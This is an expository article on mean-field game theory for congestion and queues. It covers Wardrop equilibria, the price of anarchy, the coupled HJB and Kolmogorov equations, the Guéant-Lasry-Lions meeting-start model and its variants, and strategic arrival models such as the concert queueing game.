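# Mean-Field Games for Queues and Congestion

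## Congestion with very many players: the basic ideas

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of a very large number of competing decision-makers, each too small to affect the overall outcome alone. Congestion is a natural example, since one extra car on a rush-hour motorway does not noticeably change anyone's journey, but many such cars together make up the jam. Mathematicians and engineers introduced these models in the mid-2000s, and researchers have since used them to study queues, pedestrian crowds, road traffic, epidemics and financial markets. Mean-field games are part of game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Their name and some of the methods used to analyse them come from the physics of large systems of particles.

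### Replacing the other players by a distribution

A game with a finite number N of players is called a *finite game* or *N-player game*. Each player picks a strategy, and their cost depends on that strategy and on everyone else's. A *Nash equilibrium* is a list of strategies, one per player, from which nobody can lower their own cost by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that at least one equilibrium exists if players have finitely many options and may randomise among them. However, most games have no explicit solution, and *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games beyond Perfect Homogeneity* (Laurière, 2025) cites results in complexity theory showing that equilibria are very hard to compute in general.

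The difficulty grows when the game unfolds over time. Suppose 50 people move among 10 rooms, and each would like to avoid the crowd. A complete strategy has to specify a move for each of the 10⁵⁰ possible arrangements of people. If people care only about how many others are in each room, not who they are, the number of arrangements falls to about 12.6 billion. That still requires a lot of computation for a toy problem, and the amount increases with every extra person.

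The standard theory rests on two assumptions, which Laurière calls homogeneity and anonymity. Homogeneity means that all players have the same costs and the same possible moves. Anonymity means that each player responds only to the distribution of the others, such as the number of people in each room. Under these assumptions, one can replace the N players with a *continuum of players*, an idealised population in which each player has zero weight and only the distribution matters.

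In a continuum, independent chance events average out. If each of 100 drivers tosses a fair coin to choose between two roads, the share on the first road typically differs from one half by about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 drivers the typical difference is half a percentage point, and in the continuum it is zero. The share of players in each room at each moment is therefore predictable. A player who can foresee how crowded the ten rooms will be needs only a good path through them, rather than a plan for billions of arrangements.

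The *mean field* is the population statistic that each player responds to. It can be a distribution over positions, the length of a queue, or a single number such as the time at which a meeting starts in a well-known model by Olivier Guéant, Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions. Let J(α, μ) be a player's expected cost from using strategy α when the mean field is μ. A *mean-field equilibrium* is a strategy α* and a mean field μ* that satisfy two conditions, optimality and consistency. Optimality means that J(α*, μ*) ≤ J(α, μ*) for every alternative α, and consistency means that the population produces μ* if everyone uses α*.

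A player in this definition ignores their own effect on the mean field. This is correct for a player of zero weight but slightly wrong in a finite game. A strategy taken from the continuum is therefore usually only an *ε-Nash equilibrium* in the finite game, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Under suitable conditions, ε shrinks to zero as N grows.

The two conditions also suggest a procedure for finding an equilibrium. It starts with a guess of the congestion, finds the best strategy against that guess, and then works out the congestion that would result if everybody followed the strategy. If the result matches the guess, the procedure stops. Otherwise, it repeats with the result as the next guess. A guess that comes back unchanged is a *fixed point* of this loop, and the fixed points are the mean-field equilibria.

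### Two roads

A population of drivers must get from a suburb to a station by one of two roads. Road A is long and wide and always takes 1 hour. Road B is short and narrow, and its travel time in hours equals the share of drivers using it, so it takes 36 minutes if 60% of them use it. The economist Arthur Pigou described a similar situation in 1920. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, works through it for both a continuum of drivers and a finite number.

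When the loop is applied to a continuum of drivers, if the guess is that 60% use B, then B is the faster road and everyone chooses it, so the resulting share is 100% and the guess was wrong. Any other guess below 100% fails for the same reason. If the guess is 100%, both roads take an hour and nobody gains by leaving B, so the guess is consistent with what drivers choose. In the only equilibrium, everyone takes B and spends one hour on it.

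Traffic theorists call this outcome a *Wardrop equilibrium*, a division of traffic in which every route in use has the shortest available travel time. It is a mean-field equilibrium of a game in which each player chooses a route once and the mean field is the share of traffic on each route.

A planner who assigned drivers to roads could lower the average travel time. With a share x on road B, the average is x·x + (1 − x)·1 = x² − x + 1, which reaches its minimum of ¾ of an hour at x = ½. The half sent along A still spend an hour, as they did in equilibrium, and the other half arrive in 30 minutes. The *price of anarchy* is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total a planner could achieve. Here it is 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3.

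The gap comes from the delay that drivers impose on others. Total time spent on B is x², which rises at the rate 2x as drivers join. A driver who joins experiences only x of this, as their own journey time, and the other x is delay to the drivers already there. The planner stops adding drivers to B when 2x reaches the one hour that A takes, but drivers keep joining until x reaches one hour. They behave as if they were jointly minimising x²/2 + (1 − x), when the average travel time is x² + (1 − x). Sakos notes that Wardrop equilibria solve a convex optimisation problem of this type, provided travel times are continuous and never fall as traffic rises. It follows that an equilibrium always exists, and that all equilibria of a given network have the same average travel time.

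Now let there be N drivers, with B taking k/N hours when k of them use it. Everyone on B is still an equilibrium, at an average cost of 1. But there are others. Suppose N − 1 drivers are on B and one is on A. Those on B spend (N − 1)/N of an hour and have no reason to move. The driver on A spends an hour and sees a faster road, but if that driver switched, B would have N cars on it and would take exactly an hour too. So nobody gains by moving. The average cost is

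[(N − 1)·(N − 1)/N + 1] / N = 1 − 1/N + 1/N²,

or 0.91 for N = 10 and 0.9901 for N = 100. With two drivers it is 0.75, which is the planner's optimum.

These additional equilibria exist because each real driver has weight, and so adds to the traffic on whichever road they take. A driver of zero weight on road A would save 1/N by switching, and so would switch. As N grows, this saving tends to zero, and so does the difference in average travel time between these equilibria and the continuum equilibrium. In this example, the continuum gives the worst equilibrium exactly and misses some slightly better ones. In general, the worst cases of the finite game and the continuum can differ. When each road's travel time is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic, the price of anarchy in a continuum never exceeds 4/3, whatever the network. For finite games with travel times of the same form, Sakos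 proves a bound of 5/2, which some networks reach.

The loop can fail to converge even when an equilibrium exists. Laurière (2022), in *Introduction to Mean Field Games*, gives the example of two roads that both slow down as traffic increases. Suppose the travel time on each road, in hours, equals its share of the traffic. If the guess puts everyone on the first road, everyone prefers the second. The next guess then puts everyone on the second road, and everyone prefers the first. The loop never reaches the equilibrium, which is an even split. One remedy is to let players respond to the average of all past rounds, which game theorists call fictitious play. If everyone starts on the first road and returns to it whenever there is a tie, the average share on that road runs 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½ and so on towards ½. The average converges even though the whole population still chooses the same road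 in each round.

The plain loop converges when it is a *contraction*, meaning that two different guesses always lead to results closer together than the guesses were. Laurière observes that this property is hard to ensure in many models.

### Adding time: one equation backward, one forward

In the road example, each driver chooses once. In most of the models that followed, players move through a set of states (positions in a building, places in a queue) and keep adjusting their choices. Both halves of the loop then become differential equations.

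The simplest case has a person who chooses a velocity α at each moment and whom small random jolts also push about. Effort costs ½|α|² per unit of time. Being at position x when the population distribution is m costs a further F(x, m), which is where the crowd enters. At the final time T there is a last charge G(x, m) that depends on where the person ends up. Let u(t, x) be the lowest expected cost still to come for someone at x at time t. At time T this is simply G. A moment earlier it is the cost of the best small step plus the value of u at the place where the step leads, and so on back to the start. In continuous time this backward reasoning gives the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation*:

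−∂u/∂t − Δu + ½|∇u|² = F(x, m), with u = G at time T.

Here ∇u is the slope of u in space, and the term Δu accounts for the random jolts. The term ½|∇u|², called the *Hamiltonian*, is the greatest net rate of gain from moving. Moving at velocity α adds cost at the rate ½|α|² and lowers the remaining cost at the rate −α·∇u. The gain minus the cost is greatest at α = −∇u, where it equals ½|∇u|². The person therefore walks downhill on u, faster where the slope is steeper.

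If everyone walks this way, the distribution of people moves too. The *Kolmogorov equation*, or Fokker-Planck equation, keeps the account of where they go:

∂m/∂t − Δm − div(m∇u) = 0, with m equal to the initial distribution at time 0.

The last term on the left describes people moving at their chosen velocity, and Δm describes how the jolts spread them out. *A short course on Mean field games* (Cardaliaguet, 2021) derives both equations from how players anticipate future crowding. The HJB equation takes the anticipated m as given, and the Kolmogorov equation yields the actual m. At equilibrium, the anticipated and actual m are the same.

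The value u and the distribution m are hard to find together because u is determined backward from the final time, m is determined forward from the initial time, and each depends on the other throughout. Carmona and Delarue (2012), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Mean-Field Games*, call the existence and uniqueness of solutions "a very delicate problem" for this reason. Cardaliaguet's existence proof, which assumes costs that are bounded and vary smoothly enough, makes the guessing loop rigorous. Each guessed path of distributions yields a u, which yields a new path. This map from one path to the next is continuous on a compact, convex set of paths, so by Schauder's theorem it has a fixed point. The theorem does not guarantee that repeated guessing will converge to a fixed point, or that there is only one.

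### The monotonicity condition

Uniqueness matters for anyone who wants a prediction, since a model with three equilibria does not settle how long the queue will be. The usual way to obtain it is the *monotonicity condition* of Lasry and Lions, which requires, roughly, that players dislike crowding. Let F(y, m) be the cost of action y when the population distribution is m. For any two different distributions m₁ and m₂, the condition is

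∫ [F(y, m₁) − F(y, m₂)] d(m₁ − m₂)(y) > 0.

With a finite list of actions, the integral is a sum. Each action contributes the change in its cost between the two distributions, multiplied by the change in the share of people choosing it. The sum must be positive, which means that, on balance, actions become more costly when more people choose them. For roads A and B, with shares x₁ and x₂ on B, A contributes zero because its travel time never changes, and B contributes (x₁ − x₂)². This is positive whenever the two shares differ, so the condition holds.

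The equilibrium may not be unique when people like company. Suppose there are two bars, and the disutility of an evening in either is 1 minus the share of people who choose it. The equilibria are everyone in the first bar, everyone in the second, and an even split.

Cardaliaguet gives a short proof that the condition rules this out. Suppose m₁ and m₂ are both equilibria. Since m₁ puts people only on the lowest-cost actions given m₁, the average cost given m₁ is no higher for the choices in m₁ than for those in m₂. The same holds with m₁ and m₂ swapped. Adding the two inequalities shows that the integral above is at most zero. But the condition makes the integral positive whenever the distributions differ, so m₁ and m₂ must be the same.

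Cardaliaguet considers the strict form a very strong assumption for one-shot games when F must also vary continuously with m. It is easier to meet when the cost depends on the density of people at one's own location and rises with it, which is a natural way to describe crowding. In games over time, the shape of the Hamiltonian also helps ensure uniqueness. Ferreira, Gomes and Tada (2025), in *An introduction to monotonicity methods in mean-field games*, study a stationary model in which people leave at random and new ones enter. They prove that it has at most one sufficiently smooth solution if the cost strictly increases with density, the Hamiltonian is strictly convex, and newcomers enter at every location. The last condition keeps the density above zero everywhere, which matters because the proof cannot compare how people would move in two equilibria at places where there are no people.

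Monotonicity is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. *New Uniqueness Results For A Mean Field Game Of Controls* (2024) proves that the equilibrium is unique in games, some of them already in the literature, to which the Lasry-Lions condition may not apply. It also notes that no known condition covers every game with a unique equilibrium. Monotonicity does not guarantee that the simple loop converges either. The example with two roads that both clog up satisfies monotonicity, but the loop still oscillates forever.

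### Where the theory came from

The idea of a continuum of players is much older than the term "mean-field game". John Wardrop formulated the equilibrium condition for road traffic in 1952. In economics, Robert Aumann studied markets with a continuum of traders in 1964, and in 1973 David Schmeidler defined equilibrium for games with a continuum of players and proved that one exists under general conditions. Players in these models choose once. Some other models were dynamic, notably the "anonymous sequential games" of Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal (1988), which proceed in discrete time steps. But in 2006, Huang, Malhamé and Caines still wrote in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games* that most work on large populations had used static models.

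Two groups arrived at the dynamic theory independently. One was Lasry and Lions, mathematicians in Paris, who published it in two short notes in 2006. *Jeux à champ moyen. I* starts with Nash equilibria of N players over a long run of time and derives the limiting equations as N goes to infinity. *Jeux à champ moyen. II* treats games with a fixed end date and gives general results on existence and uniqueness. Their 2007 survey, *Mean field games*, sets out examples from economics and finance.

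Huang, Malhamé and Caines came from control engineering, with problems such as power control in wireless networks in mind. They found the ordinary Nash approach impractical because every agent would need to know the state and characteristics of every other. They had each agent respond to a "mass effect" instead, and looked for one that the agents' best responses would reproduce. The solution is therefore a fixed point of the map from the mass effect to the best responses and back to a mass effect. They called this the Nash certainty equivalence principle. Their version already allowed several classes of agents with different dynamics, so the agents never had to be identical.

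The notion of equilibrium changed little. Cardaliaguet, Delarue, Lasry and colleagues (2015), in *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games*, describe a solution of the mean-field equations as playing the role of Schmeidler's equilibrium in a continuous-time game. The new formulation added a state that each player steers, noise that disturbs it, and a pair of differential equations that mathematicians already knew how to analyse one at a time. The noise in the basic model is *idiosyncratic*, meaning that it affects each player independently, so it averages out across the population. *Common noise*, such as a storm that slows every driver at once, does not average out, so the distribution of players stays random however many there are, and the forward equation becomes stochastic.

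## When does the meeting start? The model of Guéant, Lasry and Lions

In the best-known introductory example of a mean-field game, the mean field is a single number, the time at which a meeting starts. The model has idiosyncratic noise but no common noise. Olivier Guéant, who wrote a doctoral thesis on mean-field games in economics at Paris-Dauphine in 2009, developed the example with Lasry and Lions. It appears near the beginning of their 2011 lecture notes, *Mean Field Games and Applications*.

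An organiser schedules a meeting for time t. Everyone knows that it will not begin until a share θ of the participants, say 90%, are in the room. If this quorum is there by t, the meeting starts on time. Otherwise it starts at a later time T, when the quorum is complete. Each person picks a target arrival time τ but actually arrives at τ + σε. Here ε is a standard normal random number, independent from person to person, and σ measures how unpredictable the journey is. Arriving at time s costs

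c(s) = α[s − t]₊ + β[s − T]₊ + γ[T − s]₊,

where [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The α term is the damage to one's reputation from arriving after the scheduled time. The β term is the cost of missing the beginning, and the γ term is the cost of sitting in the room waiting for it.

### The best time to aim for

In a continuum, no single person can delay the meeting, so each takes T as given. Suppose someone aims one minute later. They pay α more if they turn out to arrive after t and β more if they arrive after T, but they save γ if they arrive before T. At the best target these effects balance on average:

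α·P(after t) + β·P(after T) = γ·P(before T).

Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The chance of arriving after t is then Φ((τ − t)/σ), and the condition becomes

α·Φ((τ − t)/σ) + (β + γ)·Φ((τ − T)/σ) = γ.

The left side rises with τ, so exactly one target satisfies the condition. The cost c has slope −γ before t, α − γ between t and T, and α + β after T. This slope never decreases, so c is convex and that target is the best one.

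This takes care of optimality. For consistency, let everyone have the same σ and so the same target. The share θ has arrived by τ + σz, where z is the point below which a standard normal falls with probability θ (1.28 for θ = 0.9). If people expect the meeting to start at T, it will in fact start at

T′ = max{t, τ(T) + σz},

and an equilibrium is a T for which T′ = T.

There is a shortcut to the answer when the meeting starts late. By the definition of the quorum, a share 1 − θ of people arrive after T. Putting this into the balance condition gives

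P(after t) = [γθ − β(1 − θ)]/α.

Take α = 2, β = γ = 1, θ = 0.9 and σ = 5 minutes. The right side is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4, so 40% of people arrive after the scheduled time. A normal variable exceeds its mean by at least 0.253 standard deviations with probability 0.4, so people aim to arrive 0.253 × 5 = 1.27 minutes early. The 90% quorum is complete 1.282 × 5 = 6.41 minutes after that target, so the meeting starts 6.41 − 1.27 = 5.14 minutes late.

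The guessing loop gives the same answer. If people at first expect a punctual start, their choices produce a start 3.0 minutes late. If they then expect that, the start is 4.4 minutes late, and further rounds give 4.9 and then 5.1. The loop converges because people adjust their targets by less than the full change in T, since they still care about the scheduled time. The monotonicity condition does not explain the convergence, because each person wants to be later when the others are later, which is the opposite of disliking a crowd.

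The delay is proportional to σ, so making journeys half as unpredictable would halve the delay to 2.57 minutes, while the share arriving after t would stay at 40%. Doubling α to 4 lowers that share to 20% and the delay to 2.2 minutes. Scheduling the meeting five minutes earlier moves everyone's target and the actual start five minutes earlier, so the delay does not change.

Nobody gains from the delay. If everyone agreed to aim 6.41 minutes early, the meeting would start on time. The average waiting time and average time missed would stay the same, but the reputation cost would fall, reducing the average total cost from 9.7 to 7.4, in units where a minute of waiting costs 1. But the agreement would not hold, because each person could then wait less by aiming a little later. As on the narrow road in Pigou's example, people ignore how their choice affects everyone else.

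A punctual start can also be an equilibrium. If people expect T = t, the balance condition implies that each arrives late with probability γ/(α + β + γ), which is 25% with the costs above. The meeting then starts on time if the quorum is at most 75%. For example, with θ = 0.7, people aim to arrive 3.37 minutes early and the quorum is complete 45 seconds before the scheduled time. For quorums above 75%, the meeting starts late in equilibrium, and the delay grows with θ.

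In the original model σ differs between people, and those with less predictable journeys choose different targets. The formula for P(after t) still holds for the population as a whole, because each person's balance condition holds and so the average of these conditions does too. But the start time no longer has a simple formula.

### When people keep waiting for each other

The formula gives a probability, so it makes sense only if the ratio on the right is below 1. If reputation matters less, with α = 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the ratio becomes 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and there is no equilibrium.

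Suppose people expect the meeting to start at T, an hour after the scheduled time t. Practically everyone will arrive after t, so aiming a minute later is sure to add 0.5 to a person's reputation penalty. The balance condition becomes 0.5 + 2·P(after T) = 1, and each person accepts a 25% chance of missing the beginning. But if 25% of people arrive after T, the 90% quorum is not complete until about 3 minutes after T. If people come to expect this, they aim 3 minutes later, and the start is delayed by another 3 minutes. For earlier values of T the gap is even larger, so no expected start time matches the actual one.

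In general this happens when γθ − β(1 − θ) ≥ α, that is, when the penalty for waiting is high, the quorum is high and lateness carries little stigma. Having γ < α is enough to prevent it.

Guéant, Lasry and Lions state that the map from T to T′ is a contraction on the whole interval from t to infinity, and conclude that there is always a unique equilibrium. The slope of the map, where the start is late, is

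(β + γ)f(T) / [α·f(t) + (β + γ)f(T)],

where f is the probability density of arrival times. This is always below 1, which is enough to show that there cannot be two equilibria. A contraction requires more, namely that the slope stay below some fixed number smaller than 1. When γ > α and T is very late, hardly anyone arrives near t, so f(t) tends to zero and the slope tends to 1. The proposition therefore needs an extra condition.

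One remedy is to cap T, as Guéant, Lasry and Lions do later in the same notes. If the meeting must start by some latest time, with or without a quorum, the slope has a maximum below 1 on the remaining interval and the contraction argument works. In the example with α = 0.5 and a cap of half an hour, people aim for 26.6 minutes after the scheduled time, and the meeting starts at the cap with three-quarters of them present.

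Later accounts do not always address this point. Vasiliadis (2019), in *An Introduction to Mean Field Games using probabilistic methods*, restricts arrival times to a bounded interval, where the result holds, but shows only that the slope is at most 1, which is not quite enough for a contraction. Thöni, Bachrach and Kachman (2025), in *Neural Mean-Field Games*, cite the unique equilibrium without stating conditions. The result does hold in their version because it gives the three costs equal weight, so the ratio is 2θ − 1, which is below 1 for any quorum short of full attendance.

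### A meeting of N people

Guéant, Lasry and Lions also treat the game with finitely many participants, so the meeting is a convenient example for seeing how large the error of the continuum approximation is. With N participants and a quorum of k = θN, the start time becomes random. It is the k-th *order statistic* of the arrival times, meaning the k-th smallest, unless the quorum is complete before t.

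Each person now has some influence on when the meeting starts. Consider one participant, and let A and B be the times at which the (k − 1)-th and k-th of the other participants arrive. If this participant arrives before A, they wait until the meeting starts at A. If they arrive after B, the meeting starts at B without them. If they arrive between A and B, they complete the quorum, and the meeting starts when they arrive.

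The three authors show that this game has a single symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone chooses the same target. Its size can be worked out by counting. With equal targets and equal noise, each person is equally likely to arrive first, second, or in any other place. The chance of arriving after the start is therefore (N − k)/N = 1 − θ, as in the continuum. The chance of having to wait is (k − 1)/N = θ − 1/N, because the person who completes the quorum does not wait. Ignoring the rare occasions on which the quorum is complete before t, the balance condition gives

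P(after t) = [γθ − β(1 − θ)]/α − γ/(αN).

The continuum answer is therefore off by a term of order 1/N. People in the finite game aim slightly earlier because they wait slightly less often. The results below use the original values (α = 2, β = γ = 1, θ = 0.9, σ = 5 minutes).

| Participants | Target, minutes before t | Average start, minutes after t |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.59 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 1.33 | 4.9 |
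| Continuum | 1.27 | 5.14 |

With 20 people, the target differs from the continuum target by only 20 seconds, but the average start is more than a minute earlier than in the continuum. Most of that difference comes from random sampling rather than strategy, because the 18th of 20 random arrivals comes, on average, a little before the time by which 90% of a continuum would have arrived. The start also varies from one meeting to the next, with a standard deviation of roughly 50 seconds for 100 people, whereas in the continuum it is always the same.

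The lectures obtain the correction by expanding around the continuum limit. For large N, the k-th arrival time is approximately normal with variance v/N, where v = σ²θ(1 − θ)/g² and g is the standard normal density at z. If h is a smooth function of the start time, its average over these fluctuations differs from its value at the mean by about h″·v/(2N). The printed formula has v²/2 where this expansion gives v/2, apparently by mistake, since v is already a variance. In the example v is about 73 square minutes, so squaring it would make the term about 73 times too large and give it the wrong units.

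The counting argument relies on everyone being identical and on the mean field being a single order statistic. Most finite games do not allow such a simple argument, and general results on their convergence to a continuum are much harder to prove.

### Walking to the meeting

So far each person has made one choice, and the noise has had no specified source. In a second version of the model, people have to travel to the room, and the coupled HJB and Kolmogorov equations appear for the first time in the lectures.

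The room is at x = 0, at the end of a long corridor, and people start at various points x < 0 at time 0. Each controls their velocity a, but random disturbances of strength σ also push them about. Swiecicki, Gobron and Ullmo (2015), in *"Phase diagram" of a mean field game*, who call this the "seminar problem", suggest stopping to chat or going back for a pen. Effort again costs ½a² per unit of time, and reaching the room at time s costs c(s). The lowest expected cost still to come, u(x, s), satisfies the HJB equation

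∂u/∂s − ½(∂u/∂x)² + (σ²/2)·∂²u/∂x² = 0, with u(0, s) = c(s),

and the best velocity is again a = −∂u/∂x. The density m of people still in the corridor satisfies the Kolmogorov equation

∂m/∂s + ∂(am)/∂x − (σ²/2)·∂²m/∂x² = 0, with m(0, s) = 0.

The arrival cost sets the boundary condition at the door, where the journey ends. The density is zero there because people who reach the door leave the corridor. The meeting starts at t or when the share of people still in the corridor falls to 1 − θ, whichever is later.

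These equations are easier to solve than the general system because people care about the others only through T, so m does not appear in the HJB equation. For any guess of T, one can solve the HJB equation for u, use the resulting velocities to solve the Kolmogorov equation for m, and find the actual start time. Each iteration therefore still updates only T, although it now requires solving two differential equations. With a cap on T, the possible guesses form a closed, bounded interval. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from such an interval to itself has a fixed point, so an equilibrium exists.

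Swiecicki and colleagues go further and solve both equations exactly for a given T. Substituting u = −σ² ln φ turns the HJB equation into a linear heat equation for φ, and a related substitution does the same for m. They assume γ < α throughout.

The solution is easiest to picture when the noise is very weak. With α = 2, β = γ = 1, a scheduled time of 1 and an expected start of 2, in the model's own units, what people do depends on how far away they begin:

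- Those less than 1.41 from the room pace themselves to arrive exactly at the scheduled time.
- Those between 1.41 and 2.83 away walk at speed 1.41 and arrive after the scheduled time but before the start.
- Those between 2.83 and 4.90 away adjust their speed to arrive exactly at the start.
- Those farther away walk at speed 2.45 and arrive late, since hurrying more would cost them more than it saved.

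Without noise, a whole block of people would arrive at exactly T, and the time when the room reached its quorum would be ill-defined. A little noise spreads out their arrivals and makes that time well-defined.

Suppose that everyone begins at the same distance d, far enough away to arrive after t for certain. The balance condition of the simple model carries over with one new term. Someone who walks at speed v saves effort at the rate ½v² by planning to arrive later, so that

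α + (β + γ)(1 − θ) = γ + ½v².

Solving for v and setting T = d/v gives the same formula that Swiecicki and colleagues derive from the exact solution when noise is weak. With a quorum of 90% and d = 5, the speed is 1.55 and the meeting starts at T = 3.2. The speed is positive only if γθ − β(1 − θ) < α, which is also the condition for a late-start equilibrium in the simple model.

The answer does not depend on the scheduled time t, so the meeting starts at 3.2 whether the organiser announced it for 1 or for 2. Everyone will be late in either case, and each extra minute of delay carries the same reputation penalty α, so the announcement does not change their incentives. When people start close to the room, the quorum arrives early and the meeting starts on time, with T = t. Swiecicki and colleagues find that the range in between, where the meeting starts late but the announced time still matters,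 is rather narrow, which they call "a bit disturbing" from the organiser's point of view.

Guéant, Lasry and Lions trace the weak link between the actual start and the schedule to the assumption that everyone sets out at time 0. The simple model has no common departure time, and its start moves minute for minute with the schedule. They propose letting people choose when to leave their offices and value the time they spend there, which would tie the start more closely to the schedule.

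When the noise is strong, people can no longer fine-tune their arrival, so they head for the room at nearly the top speed of √(2(α + β)) from the beginning to reduce the risk of arriving late. The three physicists map these regimes in a *phase diagram*, according to the strength of the noise and the distance people have to cover. Only the boundary between punctual and late starts is sharp; the others mark gradual changes.

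### Corridors that branch

In *A Model Problem for Mean Field Games on Networks*, Camilli, Carlini and Marchi (2015) put the same meeting at one end of a network of corridors instead of a single corridor, with shopping centres, stations and airports in mind. People walk continuously along the edges, whereas players in Guéant's separate graph models jump from node to node. The new difficulty is what happens at a junction.

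The differential equations hold along each corridor but do not determine what happens at the junctions. Camilli and colleagues assume that someone at a junction spends no time there and is equally likely to enter any of its corridors. People still steer by choosing their velocity once they are in a corridor. These assumptions require the slopes of u along the corridors, all measured outward from the junction, to add up to zero. The matching condition on m is that the total flow of people into each junction equals the total flow out. These are called Kirchhoff conditions, after Kirchhoff's law for currents in an electrical circuit.

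A change of variables again turns the system into two heat equations, one backward and one forward, linked only through the forward equation's initial condition. The main step in the existence proof is to show that people keep arriving at the door at a positive rate. If the flow could stop just as the room was about to fill, a small change in the expected start might cause a jump in the actual start. Because the flow is bounded away from zero, the actual start depends continuously on the expected start, and Brouwer's theorem gives an equilibrium below an upper bound on T.

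Camilli and colleagues also state that the equilibrium is unique if there is no cost of missing the beginning (β = 0, in the notation above), but their proof contains a sign error. They assume that two different start times are both equilibria and derive a contradiction from the corresponding equations, without using the equilibrium assumption. The same steps would rule out solutions for any two expected start times, although the paper has already proved that every expected start time has one. The error is in a boundary term, and the contradiction disappears when the sign is corrected. The proof therefore leaves open whether the equilibrium is unique on a network.

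The paper includes two computed examples. On a network of four corridors, with a meeting scheduled for 0.5 and a quorum of 50%, the loop converges to a start time of about 5.6 after six to eight rounds. On a network of 22 corridors, with two groups starting in different places and a quorum of 70%, it converges to about 24, just under the cap of 25. Because of another sign error, the equations behind these figures treat the arrival cost as something to maximise, so the examples are better evidence that the loop converges than of when such a meeting would start.

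### What "toy model" means

Guéant, Lasry and Lions called the meeting a toy problem, meaning an example small enough to show every part of the method and a prototype whose parts others could replace. The cost function, the starting rule, the noise and the geometry can each change while the loop stays the same. For instance, the simple version does not need a quorum. The lectures allow any starting rule under which the meeting never begins before t, earlier arrivals never delay the start, and delaying everyone's arrival by s minutes delays the start by at most s minutes.

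Guéant, Lasry and Lions did not intend the model as a forecasting tool. Ullmo (2015), in a talk also titled *"Phase Diagram" of a mean field game*, asked whether it helps anyone to organise a seminar and answered "Of course not". The cost function is presumably wrong, the geometry is too simple, and people's movement is simplified like the physicist's "spherical cow". No one seems to have compared the model with records of real meetings, and a figure such as 5.14 minutes follows from the assumed costs.

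Researchers have used the model much as Guéant, Lasry and Lions intended. *Mean-Field-Type Games in Engineering* (2016) moves the meeting online, keeping the same three costs and requiring a set number of participants to connect before it can begin. Thöni and colleagues use the model to test a learning method in which a small neural network adds a correction to the equations of motion. They trained the network on synthetic arrival times scattered around 15:00, and after 15 rounds a simulated population that had started around 12:00 was arriving close to 15:00. This showed that the method could fit data, but they say it added no insight into the game, and they moved on to a harder example.

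The meeting model also anticipated a class of models in which a player's only decision is when to stop. In *A Mean Field Game of Optimal Stopping*, Nutz (2016) calls the meeting model a predecessor "at least in spirit" of a game in which depositors decide when to leave a bank that becomes more likely to fail as others leave. Such games easily degenerate, because identical players with the same information tend to act at the same moment. Nutz avoids this by giving depositors different private signals. In the meeting model, everyone can aim for the same minute, and the noise in their journeys spreads out the arrivals.

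## Arriving at a queue that opens at a fixed time

People going to a meeting can all aim for the same minute, but at a ticket office with one clerk, people who arrive together have to queue. If everyone planned to arrive at the same moment, each person would do better by coming slightly earlier and being served first. An equilibrium therefore has to spread arrivals over time, even when everyone is identical and nothing disturbs their journeys. The mean field is now a curve F, where F(t) is the number of people who have arrived by time t.

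Glazer and Hassin (1983) introduced the first model of this kind in *?/M/1*. In standard queueing notation, the first symbol describes how customers arrive, M stands for exponentially distributed service times, and 1 is the number of servers. Most queueing theory takes the arrival pattern as given, but Glazer and Hassin used a question mark because they derived it from the customers' own choices.

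Haviv and Ravner (2021), in *A survey of queueing systems with strategic timing of arrivals*, describe a model in which a Poisson-distributed number of customers, with mean λ, want service from a server who opens at time 0, admits people until time T and serves μ of them per hour on average. Customers may queue before the opening, and each wants only to spend as little time in the system as possible. In equilibrium, every arrival time that customers use must have the same expected wait. Before the opening, arriving an hour later saves an hour of standing outside, so μ other people must arrive in that hour to cancel the saving. After the opening, arrivals must keep the expected number of people in the system constant until T. The arrival rate that does this has to be computed numerically, because the server may be idle at times.

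In this equilibrium, some people queue before the server starts working, which helps nobody. Haviv and Ravner report calculations by Hassin and Kleiner in which banning early queueing brings very little improvement unless the system is very heavily loaded.

### The concert queueing game

Glazer and Hassin's customers do not mind when they are served, as long as they get in before closing time. Jain, Juneja and Shimkin (2010), in *The Concert Queueing Game*, gave them a reason to hurry and removed the closing time. A customer who waits for w and completes service at time τ pays

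αw + βτ,

where α is the cost of an hour in the queue and β is the cost of finishing an hour later. The name comes from concerts with unreserved seats, but a cafeteria that opens at noon fits the formula better.

They analyse the *fluid limit*, in which the customers form a continuum of total volume Λ and the server, once open, handles a volume μ per hour. Each customer's service takes no time, but serving everybody takes Λ/μ hours. A law of large numbers justifies this limit. For any given pattern of arrivals, the suitably rescaled random queue converges to this deterministic one as the population grows.

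Suppose the server stays busy from the opening until everyone has been served. A customer who arrives at time t is number F(t) in the order of service, so they finish at F(t)/μ and wait F(t)/μ − t. Their cost is

C(t) = (α + β)F(t)/μ − αt.

Arriving an hour later reduces a customer's waiting penalty by α, but each unit of volume that arrives ahead of them adds (α + β)/μ to their total penalty. Customers are indifferent between arrival times only if these effects cancel, which requires a constant arrival rate of μα/(α + β).

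We still need to find when arrivals begin and end, and to rule out other equilibria. The server cannot run out of work before Λ/μ, because anyone yet to arrive would do better to come the moment it fell idle and be served at once. A positive volume of customers cannot arrive at the same instant, because each would on average have half the group ahead and could avoid this by coming a moment sooner. There cannot be a gap in arrivals either, because the last person before the gap could arrive at the end of it, keep the same place in line and wait less. By similar reasoning, the last person to arrive must do so at Λ/μ, just as the queue empties.

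That last person does not wait and pays βΛ/μ, so in equilibrium everybody pays βΛ/μ. Setting C(t) equal to this amount gives

F(t) = (αμt + βΛ)/(α + β),

which is zero at t = −(β/α)Λ/μ and reaches Λ at t = Λ/μ. The unique equilibrium is therefore a uniform flow of arrivals between these two times. Coming before the first arrival would mean a longer wait with no one to overtake, and coming after the last would only mean finishing later.

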